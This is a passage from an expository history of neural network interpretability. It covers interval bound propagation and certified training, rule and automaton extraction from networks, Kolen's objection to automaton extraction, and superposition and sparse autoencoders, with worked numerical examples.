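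A TREPAN tree gives an answer for every input but sometimes disagrees with the network, whereas Thrun's rules never disagree with the network where they apply but don't cover every input. The gaps are mostly near the boundary, where people are most likely to need an explanation. Thrun doubted that any technique could turn every network into a compact and accurate set of rules, and wrote that neural networks "are their own best description". He still thought the method promising for deep networks, because the small errors of approximate methods would add up from layer to layer. Those errors do add up, but the excess width of the ranges in his method also accumulates across layers.

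### Training networks to have tight bounds

Interest in bounds grew again because of adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Researchers can search for such changes, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an image of an eight for which a search with ten restarts of 200 steps each found no such change. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

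Interval bound propagation, or IBP, gives every pixel a range around its actual value and carries the ranges forward. Gowal and colleagues write each range as a centre μ and a radius r. For a layer with weights W and biases b, the new values are

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

For the unit with weights of 2 and −3, the centre is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 1.5 = −3.5 and the radius is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The range is −6 to −1, as in Levey's calculation. This form is faster because a computer needs only two matrix multiplications for each layer. The basic test, also Levey's, is that the lowest score of the right answer must be above the highest score of every other answer.

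Gowal and colleagues improved on this test by bounding the difference between two scores directly. Suppose one score is h + 1 and another is h, with h between 0 and 10. Their separate ranges, 1 to 11 and 0 to 10, overlap, so the original test fails. But the difference is always 1, so the first score is always higher. Bounding the difference removes the looseness introduced by the last layer, but not by the earlier ones.

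Gowal and colleagues' main contribution was to use the bounds during training. The training error combines the usual error on the original image with the worst-case error the bounds allow. They start with only the usual error and ranges of zero width, then slowly widen the ranges and increase the share of the worst-case error. The network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow. On a small network, a pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a rival method that used tighter bounds.

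The table shows the results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The verified error is the share of test images for which there is no proof that the network gets them right under every allowed change. If the exact solver ran out of time on an image, that image usually counted as a failure.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Error on unchanged images | Verified error, exact solver | Verified error, IBP alone |
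|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 of the full scale | 1.06% | 2.23% | 2.92% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 8.05% | 8.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 49.98% | 55.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 67.96% | 68.44% |

IBP alone proves nearly as much as the exact solver in most rows, so the training did make the bounds tight. But it greatly reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The error on unchanged images was 50.51% in the last row, compared with 16.66% with ordinary training.

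This helps someone who can choose how to train a network. It helps much less with explaining an existing network, because IBP usually gives loose bounds for networks trained in the ordinary way, and retraining would produce a different network.

### The same calculation under three names

Levey's bounds and IBP are the same procedure, and only the use in training is new. Thrun's forward pass applies the same principle but also uses limits from the layer above. His idea of splitting a box whenever a proof fails is also common today, under the name branch and bound. Splitting works on the first example above. If x lies in a piece of width 0.5, the bounds on h₁ − h₂ are −0.5 and 0.5, and with a piece of width 0.01 they are −0.01 and 0.01. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs, because cutting each of ten inputs into 100 pieces gives 10²⁰ boxes.

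It is uncertain whether IBP is a rediscovery. Gowal and colleagues say that it derives from interval arithmetic, a general technique for calculating with ranges, and that earlier papers had studied the core approach. Anyone who applied interval arithmetic to a network would arrive at Levey's formulas. Two 2026 papers that build on IBP, one about training and the other about explanations, credit it to Gowal and colleagues and cite neither Thrun nor Levey. This suggests that researchers have forgotten the older work.

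### Tighter bounds, and how much they help

A tighter method tracks how each unit depends on the input. In the first example, it would record that h₁ and h₂ both equal x, so their difference is exactly 0. Units that might be on or off are harder to track. If x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) follows a bent line that no single formula of the form ax + b can match, but straight lines can enclose it. ReLU(x) is never below 0 or x, and never above (x + 1)/2.

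Suppose x is between −1 and 1 and the output is ReLU(x) − x, which lies between 0 and 1. Bounding ReLU(x) and x separately gives an output range of −1 to 2. If we instead bound ReLU(x) below by the line x and above by the line (x + 1)/2, the output is at least x − x = 0 and at most (x + 1)/2 − x = (1 − x)/2, which is never more than 1. In this case the lines give the exact range. A method called CROWN uses lines like these, and verification programs combine it with branch and bound.

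Knowing how the network works can also shorten a proof. If we know that h₁ and h₂ are copies of each other, we can replace h₁ − h₂ with 0 without splitting the range of x.

It would be natural to expect tighter bounds to be better for training as well, but so far they mostly aren't. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the recent leading methods for training networks with guarantees still have IBP at their core. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared IBP with three successors, after tuning all four in the same way:

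- **CROWN-IBP** uses straight-line bounds for the output and moves over to plain intervals as training goes on.
- **SABR** carries a smaller box through the network, centred on a harmful change that it finds by searching.
- **MTL-IBP** combines the worst-case error from the intervals with the error on a harmful change found by searching.

For small changes, SABR generally had the best accuracy on unchanged images, while MTL-IBP gave the strongest guarantees. For changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the four methods performed about equally well. Kaulen and colleagues found only marginal progress in that setting since IBP was introduced, so the share of images with a proof is probably not far above the 32% that Gowal and colleagues reached. Some of the apparent progress in earlier papers came from poor tuning of the older methods. In the 2/255 setting, proper tuning raised CROWN-IBP's accuracy on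 unchanged images by nearly six percentage points.

Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. Researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability. When they tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10, every method did worse.

### Sufficient reasons and causes

Levey's minimal premises have a modern counterpart, called sufficient reasons or abductive explanations. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines one as a minimal set of input values that fixes the network's answer, whatever values the other inputs take within their ranges. The program that finds this set, like Levey's, removes one input at a time. If the answer could then change, it puts the input back and tries the next, whereas Levey's program stopped. The final set contains no unnecessary inputs if the program checks exactly whether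 the answer could change, but with interval bounds alone it can still include an input like the x that had no effect.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) take a different approach in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. They look for minimal sets of inputs that would change the answer if they had different values. The two networks from the discussion of ablation show how such a set differs from a sufficient reason. In both, a = b = 1, and the answer is "yes" if the output is at least 0.5.

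| Output | Sufficient reasons | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | a alone, or b alone | a and b together |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | a and b together | a alone, or b alone |

Single ablations miss the backup in the first network. Both kinds of explanation reveal it, but they require considering sets of inputs.

Levey's separate ranges, like TREPAN's invented inputs, allow combinations that could never occur. Strobel and colleagues therefore require a causal model, which describes how the inputs affect each other. Changing one input then changes the inputs that depend on it, unless the program holds them fixed.

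The worked example is another loan application. The network rates an applicant with high income, high expenses and negative cash flow as high risk, with a score of 0.66 against a threshold of 0.5. Lower expenses would reduce the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the rating. Ending the negative cash flow isn't enough by itself, because in this applicant's causal model it would also create unsecured exposure, which keeps the risk high. But if the program holds unsecured exposure at its actual value, ending the negative cash flow changes the rating to low risk, so negative cash flow is also a cause.

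Each input can be part of the cause, held fixed, or left to follow the causal model, so 28 inputs give 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations. Strobel and colleagues use intervals to check many combinations at once, leaving some inputs undecided. They carry the resulting ranges through the causal model and then the network, and split a group only if its output range crosses the threshold. On artificial problems with up to 28 inputs, every run finished within three minutes. Checking each combination separately worked only up to 20 inputs, where it took a median of 92 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds using intervals. They also tried β-CROWN, a tighter method, but it took longer on each group and didn't reduce the total time.

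They then applied the method to a network that selects which households in the US food assistance programme to check for incorrect benefits. Ignoring the links between inputs raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found this way were false according to the causal model. This is a strong argument for including the links if the causal model is right, which the method has to assume. But even 23 causes for one decision are a lot for a caseworker to read. The number can be high because the method returns every minimal cause. An exact answer can be too long to be useful, as it was for the researchers who extracted hundreds of rules from a single network.

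## Extracting finite-state machines from networks that read sequences

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it calculates new activations for its hidden units from that symbol and their previous activations. These activations are the network's state, and its only record of what it has read. After the last symbol, an output unit gives the answer, such as whether to accept or reject the sequence.

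A finite-state machine, or finite automaton, works in the same way, except that its state comes from a fixed list. For example, a machine that accepts only strings with an even number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", stays in its current state when it reads a 0, and switches when it reads a 1. The string 1101 takes it to "odd", "even", "even" and then "odd", so the machine rejects it.

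A network with one hidden unit can do the same job. Let σ be the S-shaped curve and h the unit's activation, which starts at 0. The new activation is σ(10h − 5) after a 0 and σ(5 − 10h) after a 1. The first 1 raises h to 0.993 and the next lowers it to 0.007. A 0 always keeps h on the same side of 0.5 and a 1 always moves it to the other side, so the two halves of its range behave exactly like the two states.

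### From activations to a machine

Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a procedure in the early 1990s:

1. Train a network on strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled "accept" or "reject".
2. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal parts. With N units, this gives qᴺ cells.
3. Start in the cell that contains the network's initial state. Feed in each symbol and record which cell the network moves to. Repeat this for every new cell until no more appear.
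4. Treat the cells as the states of a machine, and merge any that lead to the same answers for all possible continuations. This last step is called minimisation.

For their main test, Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random ten-state machine, which they didn't look at. They trained two networks with six hidden units and two with ten on the first 1,000 strings in order of length. Three of the four networks learned the task. They then extracted machines using several values of q. The same ten-state machine came up four times, while the others were all different and usually had more than 100 states. They chose the recurring machine, and it matched the one the program had generated.

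The networks made a few mistakes, usually on less than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the extracted machine made none on strings of any length. In *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), Giles and colleagues had found the same advantage for grammars they already knew. They attributed it to small errors that build up in a network as it reads a long string.

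A weaker version of the one-unit network shows how this can happen. Let the new activation be σ(2h − 0.9) after a 0 and σ(1 − 2h) after a 1. If the network reads four 0s, h goes from 0 to 0.29, 0.42, 0.49 and 0.52, so it ends in the "odd" half without having read a 1. An extraction with two cells misses this because it checks only the first 0, which leaves h in the lower half, and records that a 0 doesn't change the state. The extracted machine correctly tracks whether the number of 1s is odd or even, even though the network gets 0000 wrong.

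Like Towell and Shavlik's DNA rules, the extracted machine describes the task more accurately than it describes the network. Extraction with 20 cells instead of two would track h across the boundary and produce a larger machine that reproduces the network's mistake.

### Kolen's objection

The choice of cells can therefore change the result. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold*, a 1993 conference paper, that the choice can also produce a machine that isn't in the network.

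One of Kolen's arguments is that in a chaotic system, a cell can group activations that are different states. Two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. A cell groups activations that are close together, but chaos drives close activations apart, so their later outputs can differ. Kolen built a three-unit network and started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points no longer all gave the same output, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network could occupy.

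Another of Kolen's examples, which can be worked out by hand, doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole part, and repeats. If the range is divided into three equal cells, sequences starting from 0.300 and 0.301 share a cell at each of the first seven steps, but the eighth step takes them to 0.800 and 0.056. With smaller cells, numbers that start in the same cell still separate, only later. An observer who sees only the cells would think that the system moves at random, although it follows an exact rule.

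The other argument concerns a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "l" if it is on the left and "r" if it is on the right. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. The runs can be any length, depending on the wheel's speed, so checking whether a sequence follows the pattern requires unlimited counting, which no finite-state machine can do. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce a pattern that belongs to a still more complex class of languages. *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, by Kolen and Pollack, concludes that neither the number of states nor the complexity class is an objective property of a physical system.

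### How far the objection goes

The wheel example proves less than it seems to, because the jump in complexity comes from pooling wheels of every speed, not from how the observer divides one wheel. A wheel with a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs or, with three regions, at most seven different triples, and a finite-state machine can easily handle either.

A network trained to accept or reject strings also has an output that the observer did not choose, unlike the wheel. Once we fix the threshold on the output unit, each string is either accepted or rejected. If some finite-state machine accepts exactly the same strings, there is exactly one smallest machine that does. This machine is the same whatever cells we use, though the cells affect whether we find it. For the weak network above, the string 0000 is enough to show that the two-state machine is wrong.

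The chaos argument is more serious, because trained networks might be chaotic or might not be finite-state. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe recurrent networks that learn languages no finite-state machine can process. Kolen built his examples by hand, so we can't infer from them how often training produces such networks.

In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) trained networks on seven small languages that Tomita had introduced in 1982. They used only two hidden units so that a fine grid could cover the whole range of activations. They began with two cells, "accept" and "reject", and kept splitting any cell whose points led to different cells. As the grid gets finer, the number of states should settle if the network is finite-state and keep growing if it isn't.

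| Language and stage of training | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | Smallest correct machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, after 200 passes | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after 400 passes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, after 200 passes | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after 600 passes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Only the networks for languages 1 and 5 seemed to be finite-state when they had just learned their training strings. After more training, those for languages 4 and 6 seemed finite-state too, but the other three still didn't after 10,000 passes. The result for language 5 is less certain, because the count fell from 21 to 7 and a third grid might have changed it again. Blair and Pollack stress that the test provides evidence, not proof.

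In the network for language 4, the fine grid gave up to 2,564 states after 371 passes but only four after one more, although the weights had moved by a total distance of just 0.004. Both versions classified every training string correctly, so performance on those strings could not have revealed the difference. Kolen's warning therefore applies to only some trained networks, and refining the cells helps identify which.

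There are also theoretical replies. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its activations to mimic the smallest machine that performs the same computation. According to Blair and Pollack, this means that if a network robustly implements a finite-state machine, the procedure of Giles and colleagues will find it once the cells are small enough. But one first has to know that the network implements such a machine.

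Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, showed that any amount of noise reduces networks like these to the computational power of finite automata. That makes the chaos Kolen described less of a problem in principle, but the automaton may be enormous. Even without noise, two units stored as 32-bit numbers have at most 2⁶⁴ states, which is finite but can still be too many for a person to understand.

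Das and Mozer instead changed the network, adding a clustering step to training so that discrete states would form as it learned. Like training for tight interval bounds, this doesn't help explain an existing network. Kolen also accepted that the objection hardly matters to an engineer who only wants the finite-state machine and will throw the network away.

### Building the machine from the network's answers

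In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used L\* instead of treating the cells as the machine's states. L\* is Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a finite-state machine from two kinds of question. The learner can ask whether a given string is accepted (a membership query) or whether a proposed machine is right (an equivalence query). If the proposed machine is wrong, the learner receives a string on which it fails.

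The network can easily answer membership queries, as it did for TREPAN. For the weak one-unit network, L\* would learn that the empty string and 0 are accepted and 1 is rejected, then soon propose the two-state machine. An equivalence query should then produce a counterexample such as 0000. Finding one is hard because there are infinitely many strings to check.

Weiss and colleagues use cells only for this search. They start with all activations in one cell and explore the cells alongside the proposed machine. Suppose two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the proposed machine. Some continuation must separate those two states, so the program appends it to both strings and runs them through the network. If the network and the proposed machine give different outputs for either extended string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the cell was too coarse, and the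 program splits it.

A bad choice of cells can therefore no longer add a state to the final machine, because every state is based on how the network classifies actual strings. This answers much of Kolen's objection. But coarse cells can still hide a counterexample and end the search too soon. In one run, the program accepted a two-state machine when the network had learned a language that needed five states.

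The method also works on much larger networks. Omlin and Giles used networks with eight hidden values in 1996. Weiss and colleagues point out that splitting each value into only two intervals would produce 2⁵⁰ cells for even their smallest networks. When they tried the older method, it didn't finish in 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines often had over 60,000 states. Their method usually produced small machines within 30 seconds. In 36 of 54 runs on randomly generated languages, the final machine accepted exactly the language that the network had been trained on.

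One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds, so the search improves on the random queries that TREPAN relied on. But the program never extracted a good machine from this network. Its last proposal had 134 states and was little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could describe what the network had learned.

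They also trained networks to check whether parentheses were balanced, which no finite-state machine can do for unlimited nesting. Each machine that L\* produced handled nesting down to some depth, and nearly every counterexample added one more level. The depth that the final machine can handle depends on when the researcher stops the program. So for networks that aren't finite-state, the observer's choices still determine the extracted machine, as Kolen warned.

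### What the later researchers knew

Researchers in this area never forgot the early work. Weiss and colleagues build on Omlin and Giles, whom they cite and whose results they compare directly with their own. Giles was still working on the problem in 2017, when he co-authored *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* with Wang, Zhang and colleagues. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022) cites both Weiss and colleagues and a paper from 1993.

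Some of the older lessons were forgotten. Weiss and colleagues cite neither Kolen nor Blair and Pollack, who had already split cells according to where their points led. Nor do they cite CrySSMEx, an algorithm that also defines cells by what they do rather than by their shape. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied it to a network that predicted language in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*. Kolen had mentioned Angluin's algorithm in 1993 as a reason not to use neural networks to learn these languages, but more than twenty years passed before someone applied it to a trained network.

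### Is an automaton a kind of circuit?

The survey by Barez and colleagues connects this work with the search for circuits in large language models. For circuit methods that select a subset of a model's parts, the connection is only a resemblance, because an automaton lists states and transitions without showing which weights produce them, while a circuit identifies the parts but may not explain what their activations represent.

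The older work is closer to causal abstraction, which Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as the theory that one causal model can faithfully simplify a more detailed one. Cells can meet this standard. In the first one-unit network, we can set h to any value below 0.5, feed in a 1, and correctly predict that h will end up above 0.5. The two-state machine is then a complete causal account from input to output, which is more than most circuits provide. The old and new work share this principle, provided that researchers test the whole cell and not just one point in it.

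By the same standard, Weiss and colleagues' newer extraction method is further from mechanistic interpretability than the older one. Its final machine matches the network's answers, but the machine's states don't have to correspond to anything inside the network. It describes behaviour more reliably because it isn't meant to describe the mechanism.

Only part of Kolen's objection applies to circuits. Chaos matters less within one pass through a transformer, because a small difference can grow over only a fixed number of layers. When a model generates text, its output is fed back in, but choosing a token either removes a small difference or turns it into an obvious one.

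The objection about the observer's choices is harder to answer for circuits than for automata. Researchers choose the parts, the prompts, the measure of success and the cut-off, and they have no unique smallest circuit to use in correcting a bad choice. In the earlier network with output min(1, a + b), when both units are on, a circuit containing only a gives the right output, and so does an equally small one containing only b. Researchers can't use the network's output to choose between them. Learned features raise the same problem because someone has to choose the dictionary of features.

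Blair and Pollack's test could still be useful. A researcher could repeat the analysis with finer parts, more prompts or a larger dictionary, and see whether the explanation keeps growing. If it stops growing, that is some evidence that the structure belongs to the network, though analyses that share a bad assumption could also agree.

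## Features spread over many units

Researchers need a dictionary of features only if single units don't correspond to single concepts, and most of NETtalk's hidden units didn't. A year before NETtalk, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) had explained in *Distributed Representations* why this can be useful. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts, whereas in a local representation each concept has its own unit.

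### What overlap gains and costs

Spreading features over many units helps a network generalise. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the weights on the units that are active for "chimpanzee". Many of the same units are active for "gorilla", so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. If each animal had its own unit, nothing would carry over. The same overlap does harm when the facts are unrelated, an effect Hinton and colleagues call interference.

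Overlap also reduces the number of units needed. Suppose each unit responds to any point within a circular zone, and the zones overlap. The set of active units then encodes a point's position, and it changes whenever the point crosses the edge of a zone. When the zones are larger, more edges pass through any given region, so the code locates the point more precisely. With n zones of radius r in k dimensions, the precision is proportional to n · r^(k−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as precise.

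But Hinton and colleagues warned that such codes are effective only when the features present are relatively sparse, because if several points share each zone, many different arrangements of points activate the same units.

They put numbers on a similar warning with a network that links written words to meanings. Each word activates u units in a middle layer, and each of these units responds to w different words. A meaning is a set of semantic features, each shared by a fraction p of all words. A middle unit supports every feature of every word it responds to, and a feature comes on only if all u active units support it. The chance that a wrong feature comes on is

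f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

The term (1 − p)^(w−1) is the chance that none of a unit's other words has the feature. With u = 10 and w = 40, the network needs a quarter as many middle units as words. If each feature belongs to 1% of words, the chance of an error is about 1 in 78,000. It rises to 23% when each feature belongs to 5% of words, and to 85% when each belongs to 10%.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network of this kind on 20 words. Removing one middle unit typically caused a few more errors on several words rather than the loss of one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of a different word. Ablating a single unit in such a network therefore reveals little about what that unit represents.

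### Keeping track of what goes with what

Distributed codes have another difficulty, which Hinton and colleagues called the binding problem. Suppose some units stand for a dot's horizontal position and others for its vertical position. Dots at (1, 1) and (2, 2) activate the same four units as dots at (1, 2) and (2, 1), so the network can't distinguish the two pictures.

In 1990 Smolensky, the co-author of *Skeletonization*, proposed tensor products as a general solution. To bind two lists of numbers, the network multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, which gives a table. It then adds up the tables for all the pairs it has to store. "Ann likes Bob" becomes Ann ⊗ liker + Bob ⊗ liked, where ⊗ stands for this multiplication. Multiplying the total by the list for "liker" recovers who does the liking:

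Ann · (liker · liker) + Bob · (liked · liker)

If the lists for the two roles have length 1 and are at right angles, the result is exactly Ann. If they overlap by 0.1, the result is Ann plus 0.1 times Bob. Binding a list of 100 numbers to a list of 10 also takes a table of 1,000 units. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), the interpretability researcher Sharkey cites Smolensky's work as an early source for the idea that a network can add representations in the same units.

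To estimate the interference, suppose each feature is a random direction of length 1 in a space of d dimensions, and the activation is the sum of the k features that are present. The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. If the feature is present, it contributes 1 to the reading. Each other active feature contributes a random number with mean 0 and variance 1/d. These variances add up, so the noise is typically about √(k/d), which is 0.1 for k = 10 and d = 1,000.

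The noise depends on how many features are active, not on how many the network can represent. Suppose there are a million possible features, and we count a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5. With 10 active features, the typical noise is 0.1, and on average fewer than one absent feature passes the threshold. With 100, the noise rises to 0.32 and about 57,000 absent features pass.

### Superposition in toy models

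In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. Their simplest networks compress a list of features x into fewer numbers, Wx, and then approximate x with ReLU(WᵀWx + b). In one experiment, a network compressed five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

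A pentagon shows both why this works and when it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature contributes cos 72° = 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and cos 144° = −0.81 to the reading of the other two. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1:

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
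| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes all the false readings in the first two rows. In the last row, it removes both features that are present and leaves only feature 2, which is absent. If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, two or more are active together only 8% of the time, so such mistakes are too rare to do much harm.

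Elhage and colleagues described their main contribution as directly demonstrating that superposition occurs in a trained network under fairly natural conditions, and did not present the idea itself as new. They also found that features switch abruptly between being stored and not stored, and that networks can calculate absolute values of features held in superposition. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, partly because units can respond to unrelated concepts even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own.

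Elhage and colleagues credit Thorpe's 1989 article on neural codes, a 2013 review by Bengio and colleagues, and earlier interpretability papers that had speculated about superposition. They also credit compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from a small number of measurements. One version of the paper lists 57 references, which include neither the 1986 chapter nor Smolensky's 1990 paper. The web version adds work on word meanings by Arora and colleagues and a 2016 post by Goh.

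Elhage and colleagues thought their work differed notably from the neuroscience they had encountered because it treated the chance of features occurring together as central. Hinton and colleagues had already identified this as the main limit on their overlapping codes. The general idea of superposition therefore has an acknowledged origin in older work, but the 2022 paper's treatment of its dependence on sparsity seems to have come from compressed sensing, not from the connectionist chapter where Hinton and colleagues had warned about it.

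Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argued that the term "distributed representation" covers two ideas, composition and superposition. Thorpe's example has four shapes in four colours, which makes 16 objects. A local code needs 16 units, one for each object. Composition needs only eight, one for each shape and one for each colour, and the colour is easy to read off. If each object instead gets its own pattern of on and off, four units are enough, since 2⁴ = 16, but for most colours no weighted sum of the units picks out that colour. This is the most extreme form of superposition. Composition and superposition compete for the same space, because a network that must represent any combination of features has no patterns left for superposition. Olah did not claim the ideas were new and asked readers for references to earlier work.

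### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions. Elhage and colleagues called this "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem", for which methods had existed since the 1990s. Olshausen and Field had developed sparse coding in 1996 and 1997 to study how the brain might represent images. Given an activation h (for them, a patch of a photograph), the aim is to write it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary D. In a common version, the method chooses D and the strengths z to minimise

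‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces h. The second part penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. According to Barez and colleagues, the directions this line of work found in natural images matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well.

A sparse autoencoder minimises the same quantity, with network activations as the data, and differs mainly in how it finds z. Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every h, which is too slow for the billions of activations that a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder instead trains a single layer, z = ReLU(Wh + b), to predict the strengths in one step. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trace the use of sparse autoencoders on language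 to a 2018 paper on sentence representations, several years before the method became popular for transformers.

The one-step encoder can be worse than the optimisation it replaces. In the pentagon, it needs a bias of −0.31 to keep a fully active feature from switching on its neighbours. But if feature 1 has a strength of only 0.3, the bias switches it off too. Solving for z by optimisation would find feature 1 at about the right strength. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders fail to generalise to new combinations of features, and favours a return to sparse coding.

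The penalty also causes problems. Doubling a direction's length and halving its strength halves the penalty without changing the sum, so researchers usually fix all directions at length 1. Even then, the penalty makes the strengths too low. If the true strength is 1, the estimate z that minimizes (1 − z)² + λz is 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 for λ = 0.2. Newer versions avoid this shrinkage, for example by keeping the k strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

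### Entanglement under another name

In 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper objected that safety researchers had renamed an existing problem. Since at least 2012, other machine learning researchers had called representations "entangled" when the same units mix several underlying factors, and had published many papers on disentangling them. From 2017, Olah and colleagues described units that respond to several unrelated features. By 2020 they were calling these units "polysemantic" and attributing them to "superposition", with little discussion of the work on entanglement.

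The newer terms also had precedents in a 2016 paper by Arora and colleagues, who used "polysemous" and "superposition" for word representations. They found that the representation of a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each meaning, and used sparse coding to recover those directions. This is a closer precedent for sparse autoencoders than most work on entanglement.

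Casper also cited an activation function from 2022 that makes units in a layer compete, so that each responds to fewer things. Hinton and colleagues had suggested this kind of competition, called lateral inhibition, in 1986 to stop overlapping codes from getting coarser as they interact, and AlexNet later used a form of it.

One reply is that disentanglement and superposition are different problems. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Casper considered much more thorough about earlier work, Elhage and colleagues explain that research on disentanglement often assumes a few important factors account for the data, such as the angle of an object and the lighting. Superposition involves many rare features, each of little importance alone. Some readers also told Casper that restating an old idea can be useful in itself.

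The terms do mean different things. Suppose two units store two features, one along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both features, so the representation is entangled and both units are polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere and there is no superposition. Casper's charge is therefore strong for "polysemanticity", which is close to a new name for entangled units, but weaker for "superposition", which is one possible explanation of the entanglement. Someone who treated the two terms as synonyms might look for hidden extra features in a network where rotating the axes would be enough to separate the known ones.

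Sharkey notes that neuroscientists call the same phenomenon mixed selectivity and had observed it by perhaps 1998. Sharkey finds it curious that interpretability researchers started out expecting single units to have clear meanings, and then treated polysemantic units as a crisis, when neuroscientists already widely held another view. The case for calling the phenomenon forgotten is even stronger within research on artificial networks, where NETtalk's mixed units date from 1987. In a comment on the same post, Sharkey wrote that knowing the older work might have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount.

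### When different features fit the same data

The literature on entanglement contained a warning that bears directly on sparse autoencoders. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can learn disentangled factors from unlabelled data alone without further assumptions. To see why, suppose that two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, both follow the standard bell curve. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

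u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. Each mixes z₁ and z₂, but together they could generate any data that z₁ and z₂ could, so no amount of data will show which pair is right.

A further assumption, sparsity, can determine which pair of factors to choose. If z₁ and z₂ are usually zero, most data points have at most one of them active. A point with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0 has a total strength of 1, but the rotated factors describe it as 0.71 and 0.71, for a total of 1.41. Sparse coding penalizes total strength, so it selects the original pair. The proof therefore doesn't rule out sparse autoencoders, but it means their results depend on whether the features are sparse.

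Sparse coding can recover the wrong features even when the true ones are sparse. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3, each at a strength of 1, together produce the same activation as feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.62. The true description has a total strength of 2 and the false one 0.62, so sparse coding returns the false one. A method is identifiable if it recovers the true features, apart from their order and scale. Barez and colleagues explain that classical results guarantee this only when the feature directions are close enough to perpendicular, and that those in large language models probably aren't.

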